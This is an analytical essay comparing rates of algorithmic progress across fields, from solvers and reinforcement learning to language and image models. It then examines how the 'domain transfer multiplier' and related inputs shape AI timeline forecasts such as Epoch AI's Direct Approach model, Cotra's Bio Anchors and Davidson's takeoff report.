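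Progress in linear programming seems to have slowed. Ho and colleagues cite a review that found speed-ups of more than 1,000× from new versions of CPLEX between 1988 and 1995, or at least 0.43 OOM a year. The later rate of 0.05 OOM a year is about a ninth of that. The comparison is rough because the test problems differed, but it shows that the ratio between two fields' rates depends on the years it covers.

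SAT solvers, which engineers use to check chip designs, decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran 2019 solvers on computers from about 1999 and early-2000s solvers on 2019 computers. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two, because programmers write new solvers to exploit features of new chips.

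This contest gives no speed-up factor, but we can roughly estimate the algorithmic rate by assuming that software and hardware contributed equally. The rate would then be 0.15 OOM a year under Moore's law, or 0.07 if computers became only 20 times faster in 20 years, as Koch and colleagues found.

Katja Grace's 2013 survey covered six fields: SAT solving, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She found that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware. If hardware followed Moore's law, algorithms contributed 0.08 to 0.15 OOM a year. Chess is at the low end of this range. Adamczewski (2022) compared chess programs at a fixed clock speed and concluded that hardware had contributed about twice as much as software.

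These are all fields in which someone kept improving the algorithms. Sherry and Thompson (2021) tried to avoid this selection bias by using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of over 100 algorithm families, which are groups of algorithms that solve the same problem. About half of the families had improved little or not at all. For problems of moderate size, most of the others had improved about as fast as Moore's law or faster. For inputs of a million items, 30% to 43% of all the families had improved faster than hardware.

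Problem size matters because many improvements change how running time grows with the input. Suppose an old algorithm needs n² steps for n items and a new one needs n × log₂ n. The new one is 100 times faster for a thousand items, about 50,000 times faster for a million and over 30 million times faster for a billion. The same discovery therefore gives very different rates of progress for a field, depending on the problem size the researcher chooses.

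### Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error: it acts in a game or simulation, receives a score and adjusts. Each step of experience is a sample. Samples are harder to collect with a robot, which can break, than in a computer game. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, used published learning curves to find how many samples successive algorithms needed to reach the same score.

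| Tasks | Time for sample efficiency to double | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games | 10 to 18 months | 0.20 to 0.36 |
| Simulated movement, with exact positions supplied | 5 to 24 months (average 11) | 0.15 to 0.72 |
| Simulated movement, from images | 4 to 9 months (average 5) | 0.40 to 0.90 |

The ranges cover different tasks and target scores and do not include statistical uncertainty. Ho and colleagues later gave the study's doubling times as 5 to 18 months, which leaves out both extremes. The fastest rate in the second row is almost five times the slowest, so tasks within one narrow field can differ more than the averages of the three groups do.

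An algorithm can need fewer samples but more compute. Rainbow, an Atari-playing system from 2017, became more than ten times as sample-efficient after researchers changed its settings so that it updated its network more often for each sample. One version of this change used 32 times as much compute per sample. If that version needed about a tenth as many samples, its total compute roughly tripled. Dorner notes that most other improvements added much less compute, but rates of progress in sample efficiency probably still overstate progress in compute efficiency.

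The emphasis on sample efficiency also changed during the period. Between 2015 and 2020, the largest Atari projects went from 200 million to 90 billion frames per game, and Dorner estimates that about half of the rise in the best scores came from using more samples. Around 2019, more researchers began competing to build systems that need less experience. Part of the measured progress therefore came from adjusting existing methods to a new goal, which can't continue for long.

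The fast rates for movement from images are the least reliable, because the benchmark dates only from 2018. If the trend on one of its tasks continued, a simulated figure would learn to walk moderately well from a single sample within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible. Dorner also chose popular benchmarks, and researchers tend to keep using benchmarks on which they make progress. He could not measure a trend for physical robots because too few teams had published results on the same tasks.

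### Ratios to the image-classification rate

Epoch AI's default baseline is 0.40 OOM a year, which comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's statistical model of image classification. Dividing another field's rate by 0.40 gives the multiplier that field would have needed.

| Field | What improved | OOM a year | Ratio to 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, about 2001–2020 | Solving time | 0.05 | 0.1 |
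| Mixed-integer programming, about 2001–2020 | Solving time | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| Mixed-integer programming, 1991–2015 | Solving time | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Mixed-integer programming, 21 years of commercial releases | Solving time | 0.28 | 0.7 |
| SAT solving, about 1999–2019 | Problems solved | 0.07 to 0.15 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Grace's six fields | Various | 0.08 to 0.15 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Atari games | Samples | 0.20 to 0.36 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
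| Simulated movement, exact positions | Samples | 0.15 to 0.72 | 0.4 to 1.8 |
| Simulated movement, images | Samples | 0.40 to 0.90 | 1.0 to 2.3 |
| Text prediction, statistical model | Training compute | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| Image classification, retrained models | Training compute | 0.23 | 0.56 |

Such a table can be misleading because the ratio can vary within a single domain. The last row compares image classification with itself, using the rate that Hernandez and Brown got by retraining old and new designs, and the change of method alone gives a ratio of 0.56. The three rows for mixed-integer programming have ratios from 0.2 to 0.7.

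The rows also measure different things. A solver's running time is more like the compute needed to run an AI model than the compute needed to train one, and the number of samples is a third quantity. The low ratios for classical algorithms are therefore weak evidence about how fast training efficiency would improve in a new area of machine learning.

Researchers have measured training compute by both methods only for text and images. The rate used here for retrained language models is 0.20 OOM a year, from *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. Each cell is a text rate divided by an image rate.

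| | Images, retrained (0.23) | Images, statistical model (0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| Text, retrained (0.20) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Text, statistical model (0.45) | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Text and images improve at about the same rate when the methods match. With different methods, text appears to improve either half as fast as images or twice as fast. Comparing the revised LSTM experiments with the retrained image models gives a text-to-image ratio of 1.4, but this figure depends on extrapolation to much larger models.

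The ratio of 1.1 is the best available estimate for any pair of domains. Overlapping teams estimated the two rates by fitting similar equations to published results. A shared error, such as the selection bias that Whitfill describes, would partly cancel in the ratio if it pushed both rates in the same direction. The ratio is still very uncertain, because the halving times have 95% intervals of 4 to 25 months for images and 4.5 to 14.3 months for text. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 3.

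Differences in research effort explain part of the variation between fields. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists published estimates of the return on software research, which is the rate of progress divided by the growth of research input.

| Field | Return | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
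| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

The return on research effort in chess is about two-thirds of that in computer vision, but the raw rate of progress is only about a fifth as high, assuming hardware followed Moore's law and software contributed half as much. Slower growth in research effort may explain much of this gap, rather than chess programs being harder to improve. The figures come from different studies and the ranges overlap, but they suggest that a forecaster should ask how fast research in the new field will grow. If returns are equal, a field whose research input grows half as fast would progress half as fast.

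### Prices for science, mathematics and coding

A fairer comparison applies one method to several subjects over the same period. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) does this for the price of running language models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (science questions), OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering). It combines prices from April 2024 to late 2025 with the number of tokens each model used, so that a model with a low price per token but very long answers does not look cheaper than it is.

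For each benchmark, the paper fits an equation that predicts the logarithm of the price from the score and the date. The date coefficient shows how fast the price of a given score fell. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The paper then removes the effect of cheaper hardware, which it puts at 30% a year.

| Subject | Models | Yearly fall in price, net of hardware | 90% interval | OOM a year |
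|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | All | 3.7× | 1.7× to 8.1× | 0.57 |
| Science | Open-weight | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | All | 8.2× | 3.7× to 18× | 0.91 |
| Mathematics | Open-weight | 3.3× | 1.4× to 7.9× | 0.52 |
| Coding | All | 3.3× | 0.5× to 23× | 0.51 |

Among all models, the rate for mathematics is 1.6 times the rate for science. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the ratio is 1.0. Gundlach and colleagues argue that open-weight prices follow technical progress more closely, because many companies can offer the same model and none can charge much above cost. If so, competition rather than better algorithms caused much of the faster price decline in mathematics. Alternatively, companies with closed models may have made faster progress in mathematics than open developers did. Price data alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

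The coding estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its interval includes no progress. If every model in the dataset is included instead of only the best-value ones, coding falls to 1.1× a year, while science is at 2.6× and mathematics at 4.9×, and the ratio of coding to science drops from 0.9 to 0.1. Among all open-weight models, the estimate for science is below 1, meaning that prices net of hardware rose slightly, so a ratio to it isn't meaningful.

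The rate depends more on the difficulty of the questions than on their subject. The total price of a top-level score in science fell 31× a year, while the price of a low score fell only 1.7×. Removing the effect of hardware leaves about 22× and 1.2×, or 1.34 and 0.08 OOM a year. Comparing domains at different levels, such as top-level science with low-level mathematics, can therefore give a misleading multiplier.

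These rates also describe the price of running models, and developers can use more compute in training to make a model cheaper to run. Training efficiency may therefore have improved at different rates in science and mathematics, even if prices followed the same trend in both.

### Capability scores by subject

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, but its *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using them for long-term rates. Both are variants of Epoch AI's general Capabilities Index, which uses the same equation as the 38-benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues. Each takes the difficulty of its benchmarks from the general index and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The mathematics index would therefore rise by 20 points between those two models even if mathematical ability had improved twice as fast as everything else.

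The indices can show which models are better at one subject than at others. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general score of 164 but led in software engineering with 167. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Anthropic's models have been relatively strong in software engineering and weak in mathematics, although the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. The leader in one subject is often not the leader in another, and a rate measured from the leading models depends partly on what their developers chose to work on.

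Trends in different domains can be compared using METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's driver-assistance software. Horizons doubled about every 3 months on competition mathematics, about every 4 months since 2024 on METR's own software and research tasks, and about every 20 months in self-driving. Relative to METR's own tasks, the doubling rate was about 1.3 times as high for mathematics and 0.2 times as high for driving.

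METR found that time horizons in computer use, where a model operates programs and websites, were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning tasks but grew about as fast. If horizons double every four months, a 50-fold gap amounts to a delay of just under two years. In a forecast, a later starting point with a rate multiplier near 1 fits this pattern better than a low multiplier, which would make the gap grow every year.

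Ratios of horizon growth are not ratios of algorithmic progress, because horizons also grow when developers use more compute. With the compute slope that Whitfill and colleagues estimated for software tasks, and compute growing 4× a year, algorithmic progress in natural-log points is

(yearly growth of the horizon) / 0.454 − 1.39

A horizon that doubles every 4 months grows by 2.08 natural-log units a year, which implies algorithmic progress of 3.2 units, or 24× a year. Mathematics, where the horizon doubles every 3 months, would give 4.7, or about 110×. Driving, where it doubles every 20 months, would give −0.5, meaning that algorithms got worse, which is not believable. More likely, compute for driving grew more slowly than compute for language models, or had a different effect on the horizon. To estimate an algorithmic rate for a new field, a forecaster needs that field's own compute trend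 and scaling slope, which almost nobody has measured outside text and images.

The horizon estimates also vary in quality. For benchmarks with only an overall score, METR assumed that success falls with task length in the same way as on its own software tasks. On a programming benchmark with better data, this assumption gave a faster trend than the full method. The human times for the mathematics and programming contests came largely from one researcher's experience as a contestant. For driving, the researchers used reports of how far Teslas travel before their owners have to take over, but they think Waymo's cars are probably far ahead, so the trend describes only Tesla's product. On some video benchmarks, longer videos were hardly more difficult for models than short ones, so a time horizon made no sense.

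The choice of domains is a bigger problem. Developers can improve quickly on tasks that are cheap to run and easy to score, and benchmarks consist almost entirely of such tasks. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, require skills that these benchmarks mostly do not test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its main tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The measured ratios may therefore be too high for other kinds of work.

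### Techniques that move between fields

Fields share techniques, which is one reason to expect their rates of progress to be similar. The best-known example is the Transformer, which its inventors built to translate text. Researchers later adapted it to images by cutting each picture into small patches and treating the patches like words. By 2022, Vision Transformers were among the most accurate models in Erdil and Besiroglu's dataset.

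Nobody has measured the Transformer's gain in vision and language under matched conditions. Erdil and Besiroglu's equation has no term for a model's design, so it cannot isolate the Transformer's effect. The miniature Vision Transformer in Karpathy's handwriting experiment did poorly, so the design brought no gain at that scale. In text, even the small Transformers in the LSTM experiments had a sixfold advantage.

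Scale may explain this better than the difference between words and pictures does. The older image networks have a useful built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together and that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. A Transformer has to learn this from examples, which takes data and compute. Researchers who ran only small experiments would therefore have concluded that the technique does not transfer to images, although it later did very well there. Tests of language-model techniques in robotics or biology carry the same risk if they are much smaller than the systems of interest.

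Some reinforcement learning techniques also come from image recognition. For movement tasks with images as input, Dorner found that some of the most sample-efficient methods train the network to respond similarly to altered copies of the same frame, a technique common in image classification. This may have contributed to the fast progress on those tasks. Other improvements in his study, such as using the same experience for several updates, address a problem specific to learning by trial and error and are less useful for image classification.

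Borrowing can also make a field's rate look faster than it will remain. Suppose a field adopts an existing technique that cuts the compute it needs by 10×, and makes no other progress for ten years. Its rate is 1 OOM per year if measured over the year of adoption, but 0.1 OOM per year over the whole decade. A field that has recently adopted the main methods of language modelling may be in such a year, and a ratio calculated from that period would be much too high for a long forecast.

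### Whether training on mathematics and code helps elsewhere

Much of the progress since late 2024 came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. If the resulting skills carry over to other work, recent rates may apply broadly. If not, a forecaster should use a lower rate for work that is hard to check.

The evidence on this is indirect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found one in three: the general index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best description of all three was a separate trend for reasoning models, two to three times as steep as the trend for other models.

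The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It also tests programming, but a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such conditions. If that is right, the gains depended on how closely a task resembled the training, even within programming. But the data included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the researchers could easily have missed a real acceleration.

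All three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI cautions that harder-to-verify work may not have sped up in the same way. The fast growth of horizons in computer use could come from gains spreading between domains or from separate training for each domain, since developers also train models directly on copies of websites and other software.

To test transfer directly, researchers could train one copy of a base model with reinforcement learning only on mathematics and code, then compare it with an untreated copy on unrelated work. The comparison would have to account for the extra compute that longer answers use. Trends in published scores cannot isolate the effect of this training, because developers increased reinforcement learning, answer length and the compute for running models at about the same time.

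## The domain transfer multiplier in forecasts

Forecasters who use a domain transfer multiplier have had to choose it by judgement, because researchers have measured too few ratios between different fields' rates of algorithmic progress. The term comes from the *Direct approach interactive model*, which Epoch AI published in 2023 to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Other forecasters have made a similar adjustment without naming it, and several recent ones make no such adjustment.

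### The structure of the Direct Approach model

The model compares the effective compute that developers can afford each year with the amount they would need to train a transformative system. Epoch AI estimates the requirement by using the Chinchilla scaling law to calculate how much compute a language model would need before a human judge had to read a very long text to tell the model's writing from an expert's. The default range for this length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and a typical scientific paper has about 5,600.

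The effective compute available in a given year is

A × I × F

where I is the money spent on the largest training run, F is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and A is the compute efficiency gain since 2022. The researchers repeated the calculation many times with random values for the inputs. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of these simulations in which the available compute had passed the requirement.

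Each simulation has its own yearly rate of algorithmic progress, r, which is a baseline rate R multiplied by a domain transfer multiplier M:

r = R × M

Without a limit, the gain in year t would be 10^(r × (t − 2022)). The model also sets a maximum gain of 10^a, so that

A = κ(10^(r × (t − 2022)), 10^a)

κ(v, l) = l × (1 − e^(−v / l))

When v is far below the limit l, the function κ returns almost exactly v. When v is far above l, it returns l. The appendix to the model gives these distributions for the three inputs:

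| Input | Distribution | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate R, in OOM a year | Normal(0.550, 0.156) | 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.75 |
| Domain transfer multiplier M | Lognormal(−0.410, 0.488) | 0.66 | 0.36 to 1.24 |
| Limit a, in OOM | Lognormal(1.65, 0.656) | 5.2 | 2.2 to 12 |

The two numbers for a lognormal distribution are the mean and standard deviation of the natural logarithm, so the median multiplier is e^(−0.410), or 0.66. About 80% of the draws are below 1, which means that under the default setting, progress is likely to be slower than in image classification.

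Epoch AI took the multiplier from an internal poll. It does not report how many people answered or what reasons they gave. It also used polls to estimate the limit on algorithmic progress, the future gains from specialised hardware and two inputs to the compute requirement. Epoch AI calls one of those two, the extra text a human judge would need compared with an ideal judge, perhaps the most subjective input of all.

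The multiplier from the poll adds more uncertainty to the yearly rate than the baseline does. Its 80% interval spans a factor of 3.5, while the baseline interval in the appendix spans a factor of 2.1. On a logarithmic scale, the multiplier accounts for about 70% of the variance in their product. This product, the yearly rate, has an 80% interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.72 OOM a year, or 1.5× to 5.2×.

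### Ten years of progress under the default settings

With the median baseline and multiplier, the rate is 0.55 × 0.66, or about 0.37 OOM a year, which gives a gain of about 4,500× over ten years. The table also shows the two ends of the multiplier's 80% interval and repeats the calculation with the baseline of 0.40 from the model's main text. The last column applies the median limit of 5.2 OOM, or about 160,000×.

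| Baseline | Multiplier | OOM a year | Yearly factor | Ten years, no limit | Ten years, median limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 1.6× | 90× | 90× |
| 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 2.3× | 4,500× | 4,400× |
| 0.55 | 1.24 | 0.68 | 4.8× | 6.6 million× | 160,000× |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.4× | 26× | 26× |
| 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 1.8× | 450× | 450× |
| 0.40 | 1.24 | 0.50 | 3.1× | 91,000× | 70,000× |

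The limit takes effect abruptly because κ applies to the gain itself, not its logarithm. At the median rate of 0.37 OOM per year, progress continues at almost full speed until about 2033 and has nearly stopped by 2038. The limit is also very uncertain. In about 29% of draws it is below 3.65 OOM, so even the median rate would reach it within ten years.

How much the multiplier affects a forecast date depends on how fast physical compute grows. With the baseline of 0.40 and physical compute growing 5× a year, a developer would reach 1,000 times today's effective compute in 2.5 to 3.6 years across the multiplier's 80% interval. If physical compute stopped growing, it would take 6 to 21 years. Errors in the multiplier therefore matter little while training budgets are rising quickly, but they could dominate a forecast in which budgets level off.

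Under its default settings, the model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median date of 2029. Epoch AI warns that these figures illustrate what well-informed extrapolation would predict and are not its overall view. It switched off the interactive version in March 2024, so readers can no longer change the multiplier on the page, but the code is public.

### Two baselines in one model

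The model's main text gives a baseline of 0.4 OOM a year, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775, and cites Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image classification as the source. The appendix gives a mean of 0.550 and an interval of 0.35 to 0.75. The update log on the same page explains most of the difference.

| Period | Source of the baseline | 80% interval | Midpoint | Ten-year gain with a multiplier of 0.66 |
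|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 31 July 2023 | Internal poll | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.55 | 4,500× |
| Until 20 October 2023 | Image classification | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.43 | 710× |
| Since 20 October 2023 | Image classification | 0.244 to 0.775 | 0.51 | 2,400× |

The distribution in the appendix exactly matches the interval from the first poll and was apparently never updated. The appendix figures for growth in spending on training runs also match an older interval, 34% to 91% a year, which Epoch AI replaced in October 2023. Anyone who copies the distributions from the appendix is using a baseline that Epoch AI had already abandoned. The log includes a reason for the October change to spending but none for the change to algorithmic progress that month.

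Even the current interval, 0.244 to 0.775, leaves the centre of the baseline unclear. A normal distribution fitted to it, which is how the appendix treats the older interval, is centred at 0.51. A lognormal distribution is centred at 0.43, closer to the 0.40 in the text. With the median multiplier, the ten-year gain is 2,400× for the normal fit, about 770× for the lognormal fit and 450× for the text's 0.40.

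A more serious problem is that the log records no change to the multiplier when the baseline moved from the staff's judgement to a published image rate. The multiplier is a ratio, so its value depends on the baseline. Suppose the poll's respondents expected algorithms for transformative AI to improve by about 0.37 OOM a year, and chose 0.66 because they assumed a baseline of 0.55. If the baseline falls to 0.40, the same belief implies a multiplier of 0.91. Keeping it at 0.66 lowers the expected rate to 0.27, although nobody has learned anything new about transformative AI.

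It is also unclear which field the first poll was about. The baseline appears in the appendix as an extrapolation from computer vision, but the poll appears in the log only as an estimate of algorithmic progress. If respondents were already thinking of transformative models, the multiplier reduced their estimate a second time.

### Cotra's and Davidson's reductions

Three years earlier, Ajeya Cotra had made a similar adjustment in her Bio Anchors forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reprints her explanation. She started from the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for image classification, and from a colleague's summary of Katja Grace's work on six fields, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. She then lengthened the halving time to between two and three years.

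Cotra gave three reasons for expecting slower progress towards transformative AI. The measured rates came from narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could work on directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers could only indirectly reduce the compute it would need, through improvements in image classifiers or language models that happened to carry over. And halving that compute might require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control.

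The middle of her range, 30 months, implies a multiplier of 16 / 30, or 0.53, on the rate from Hernandez and Brown. Relative to the nine months that Erdil and Besiroglu reported two years later, it implies a multiplier of 0.30. The 0.53 figure is close to the 0.66 from the later poll, but the two aren't independent evidence for a discount of that size, because people at Epoch AI knew her work well and cited it as the closest model to their own.

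Cotra lengthened the halving time from 16 to 30 months. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model, and that some readers might reasonably shorten the halving time instead. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounted for a little under half of the fourfold gap between her rate and the 3× a year observed since, and the 16-month baseline accounted for the rest.

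*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error in the baseline to the choice of target, arguing that matching AlexNet was an easy task and that progress is faster on hard ones. The image data only weakly support this explanation, since Hernandez and Brown found nearly the same halving time when they used ResNet-50's accuracy, a harder target.

The 3× rate also doesn't show whether a reduction was justified in principle. It measures progress in text prediction, another narrow task with a clear benchmark, and Cotra argued that such rates overstate progress on broader work. Someone who accepts her reasons could apply a multiplier of 0.53 to the orders of magnitude in 3× a year and get 1.8×. The comparison does show that her final number was too low for language models, which have turned out to be the main route to more general systems.

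The error had a large effect on forecast dates. According to an analysis by John Crox that the essay summarises, effective compute has grown 10.7× a year, with a factor of 3.6× from physical compute and 3.0× from algorithms. If the algorithms factor were 1.3×, the total would have been 4.7×. Growth of ten orders of magnitude takes just under 10 years at the higher rate and 15 at the lower.

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) builds on Cotra's forecast and adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. According to Epoch AI's review of software progress, Davidson also reduced the rate for progress on targeted benchmarks, using an argument similar to Cotra's. His starting rate was about the same as hers. When Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures for compute and algorithms into Davidson's model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

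Anson Ho, who wrote the review, accepts the concern about benchmarks but gives it less weight. He thinks that tuning to benchmarks should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise to some extent, though he can't be more precise. That would mean a multiplier a little below 1. Neither he nor Cotra had a measurement of progress on ordinary work to compare with the benchmarks, so they disagree about how far skill on a test carries over to that work.

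### Forecasts that use language-model rates directly

Cotra's way of converting better algorithms into equivalent training compute became standard. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces it through Davidson's model to GATE, a later economic model from Epoch AI. But once researchers had measured rates for language models, forecasters had little reason to start from images. Many began to use the new rates without adjustment, which is equivalent to setting the multiplier to 1 in the Direct Approach model.

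*From AGI to ASI*, from Google DeepMind, multiplies annual gains of 1.5× from better hardware, 2.5× from higher investment and 3× from better algorithms to get 11.25×, which it rounds down to 10×. It then considers what would happen if this growth continued for a decade in AI systems that can do most human cognitive work and beyond. It gives the 3× for algorithms as the rate for image classification, although the two image studies it cites found 1.7× and 2.5×. It adds that language studies found similar or faster progress.

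Applying the median multiplier of 0.66 to the algorithmic part would lower it from 3× to 2.1× a year, and the total from 11.25× to 7.8×. Over ten years, effective compute would grow about 800 million-fold instead of 32 billion-fold. This 40-fold difference is small beside the total growth, and the report already removes about a third of it, on a logarithmic scale, by rounding down to 10× a year. The researchers describe their estimate as conservative and warn that the true figure could be much larger or smaller.

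The multiplier hardly matters for some questions. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare developers whose training spending stays constant with developers whose spending grows exponentially. They apply the same yearly factor for better algorithms and data to both groups and to every kind of capability. They prove that the gap between the groups eventually closes on any performance measure with a maximum, such as a test score capped at 100%. The proof holds for any growth factors above 1, so slower algorithmic progress in some field would delay the convergence but not prevent it.

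A forecaster who predicts a date without the multiplier implicitly sets it to 1, which assumes that algorithms for the target field improve exactly as fast as those for text prediction or benchmark questions. That may well be the best single guess, but fixing the value at 1 removes the uncertainty that the multiplier was meant to represent.

### A constant ratio

In the Direct Approach model, each simulation draws one multiplier and keeps it until the limit takes effect. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts that Apollo Research founder Marius Hobbhahn had criticised Cotra's model for treating important inputs as fixed single values instead of distributions that change over time. The Direct Approach model addresses part of this criticism by using a distribution for the rate, but the rate doesn't change from year to year within a simulation.

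At least over a decade, changes in the multiplier would matter less than an error in its average. With the baseline of 0.40 OOM per year, a constant multiplier of 0.66 gives 1.3 OOM after five years, while one that rises steadily from 0.33 to 1 over ten years gives 1.0. The totals are about equal after ten years. They then diverge, which matters because the model runs to 2100.

A multiplier also cannot represent a sudden breakthrough. Cotra treated the discovery of a method that makes an impossible training run feasible as a separate possibility from steady improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, objected to her whole approach partly because he expected new paradigms that no rate of algorithmic progress could capture. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that by early 2026 no such shift had occurred and that progress had been smooth enough to measure. This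 supports extrapolation within language models, but it is weaker evidence about a field such as robotics, where the methods are less settled.

The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress comes from experiments and is driven by the compute available for them, so a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. They note that this assumption is open to dispute and rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. In the Direct Approach model, spending on the largest training run levels off as it approaches a fixed share of world output (median 0.14%, or about $165 billion in 2023), but algorithmic progress continues at the same rate r.

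If the scale dependence found in the LSTM experiments holds, cutting compute growth from 0.70 to 0.20 OOM a year would slow algorithmic progress by about 0.17 OOM a year, more than half of the 0.27 in the median case with a baseline of 0.40. A multiplier that was right while compute grew rapidly would be too high once that growth slowed, even if the relationship between the two fields had not changed.

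### Independent draws

The model draws the baseline and the multiplier independently, which is hard to justify because the baseline is the multiplier's denominator. If the true rate for language models is 0.45 OOM a year, a forecaster who accepts the retraining experiments' estimate of 0.23 for images needs a multiplier of 2.0, while one who accepts the statistical study's estimate of 0.40 needs 1.1. Independent draws can combine the high baseline with the high multiplier and give 0.78 OOM, or 6× a year, which neither forecaster believes.

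Errors in the baseline should therefore tend to come with opposite errors in the multiplier. If the logarithms of the baseline and multiplier had a correlation of −0.5, the 80% interval for the yearly rate would span a factor of about 3, instead of a little over 4 with independent draws. The correlation could also be positive. If gains depend strongly on scale, progress in image models could be faster than measured, and progress in much larger systems could be faster still. A correlation of +0.5 would widen the interval to a factor of about 6. Nobody has estimated the correlation, so forecasters can only try several values.

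The multiplier's distribution, Lognormal(−0.410, 0.488), also puts the chance of a multiplier below 0.1 at only about 1 in 20,000. Yet linear programming improved at about a tenth of the image rate after 2001, and about half of the classical algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson studied hardly improved at all. Neither is a close comparison to AI, and a field that attracts as much money as AI is unlikely to stop improving. But for a narrow field with little research, the distribution should give more probability to very slow progress.

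### Counting the same adjustment twice

The risk of double counting is greatest when the baseline already comes from the target field. A multiplier for moving from images to transformative AI combines at least two judgements, one about how image models differ from language models and one about how benchmarks differ from useful work. A forecaster who switches to a baseline from language models has already accounted for the first difference and should keep only the second judgement.

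For text and images the statistical studies give a ratio of about 1.1. If that is right, a multiplier of 0.66 from images corresponds to 0.66 / 1.1, or 0.60, from text. The two routes then agree:

0.40 × 0.66 ≈ 0.45 × 0.60 ≈ 0.27 OOM a year

Applying the original 0.66 to the text rate gives 0.30, which is only slightly too high because text and images happen to have similar rates. The mistake would be larger with a baseline from a field that differs more from images, or with a baseline of 6× or 10× a year from recent benchmark scores. Those benchmark rates may include rapid gains in mathematics and coding from training aimed at those tasks, so Cotra's reason for a reduction applies more strongly to them than to text prediction.

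Forecasters who adopt a faster rate also need to reconsider the limit on algorithmic progress. The poll's median estimate of the limit was 5.2 OOM beyond the algorithms of 2022 or 2023 (the text and the appendix give different starting years). If progress had matched Anson Ho's estimate of 10× a year since 2022, developers would reach that limit by early 2027. Keeping the old limit would therefore mean predicting that algorithmic progress is about to end, which nothing in the evidence for the faster rate suggests.

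The adjustment to the compute requirement may also overlap with the baseline rate of algorithmic progress. The Direct Approach estimates an upper bound, because training a model to imitate human experts may not be the most efficient way to automate their reasoning. Epoch AI therefore multiplied the requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP by 5/7 on a logarithmic scale, so that a requirement of 10^32 FLOP, for example, becomes 10^30. This reduction equals about five and a half years of progress at the median rate of 0.37 orders of magnitude per year. There is no overlap if the baseline covers only better ways of training similar models. But if it includes reinforcement learning and other departures from imitation, as some recent rates do, part of the same improvement is counted twice, because it both lowers the requirement and raises the available effective compute.

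### Differences in level

Fields can differ both in how much compute a given ability takes and in how fast that amount falls. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* addresses the first difference by estimating how much more effective compute AI would need to go from performing 20% of human cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to performing all of them.

Davidson draws on an extrapolation of benchmark scores from the GPT series. In it, the first benchmark to pass 90% needs four or five orders of magnitude less compute than the last, depending on the curve. He lowers this to three to allow for better scaling laws, then adds two because real work is more varied than a set of benchmarks. He also compares GPT-1 with AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II by reinforcement learning. The two had similar numbers of parameters, but AlphaStar took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train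 and GPT-1 about 10^19. After weighing several such comparisons, he settles on a gap of about four orders of magnitude and says one or eight would not surprise him.

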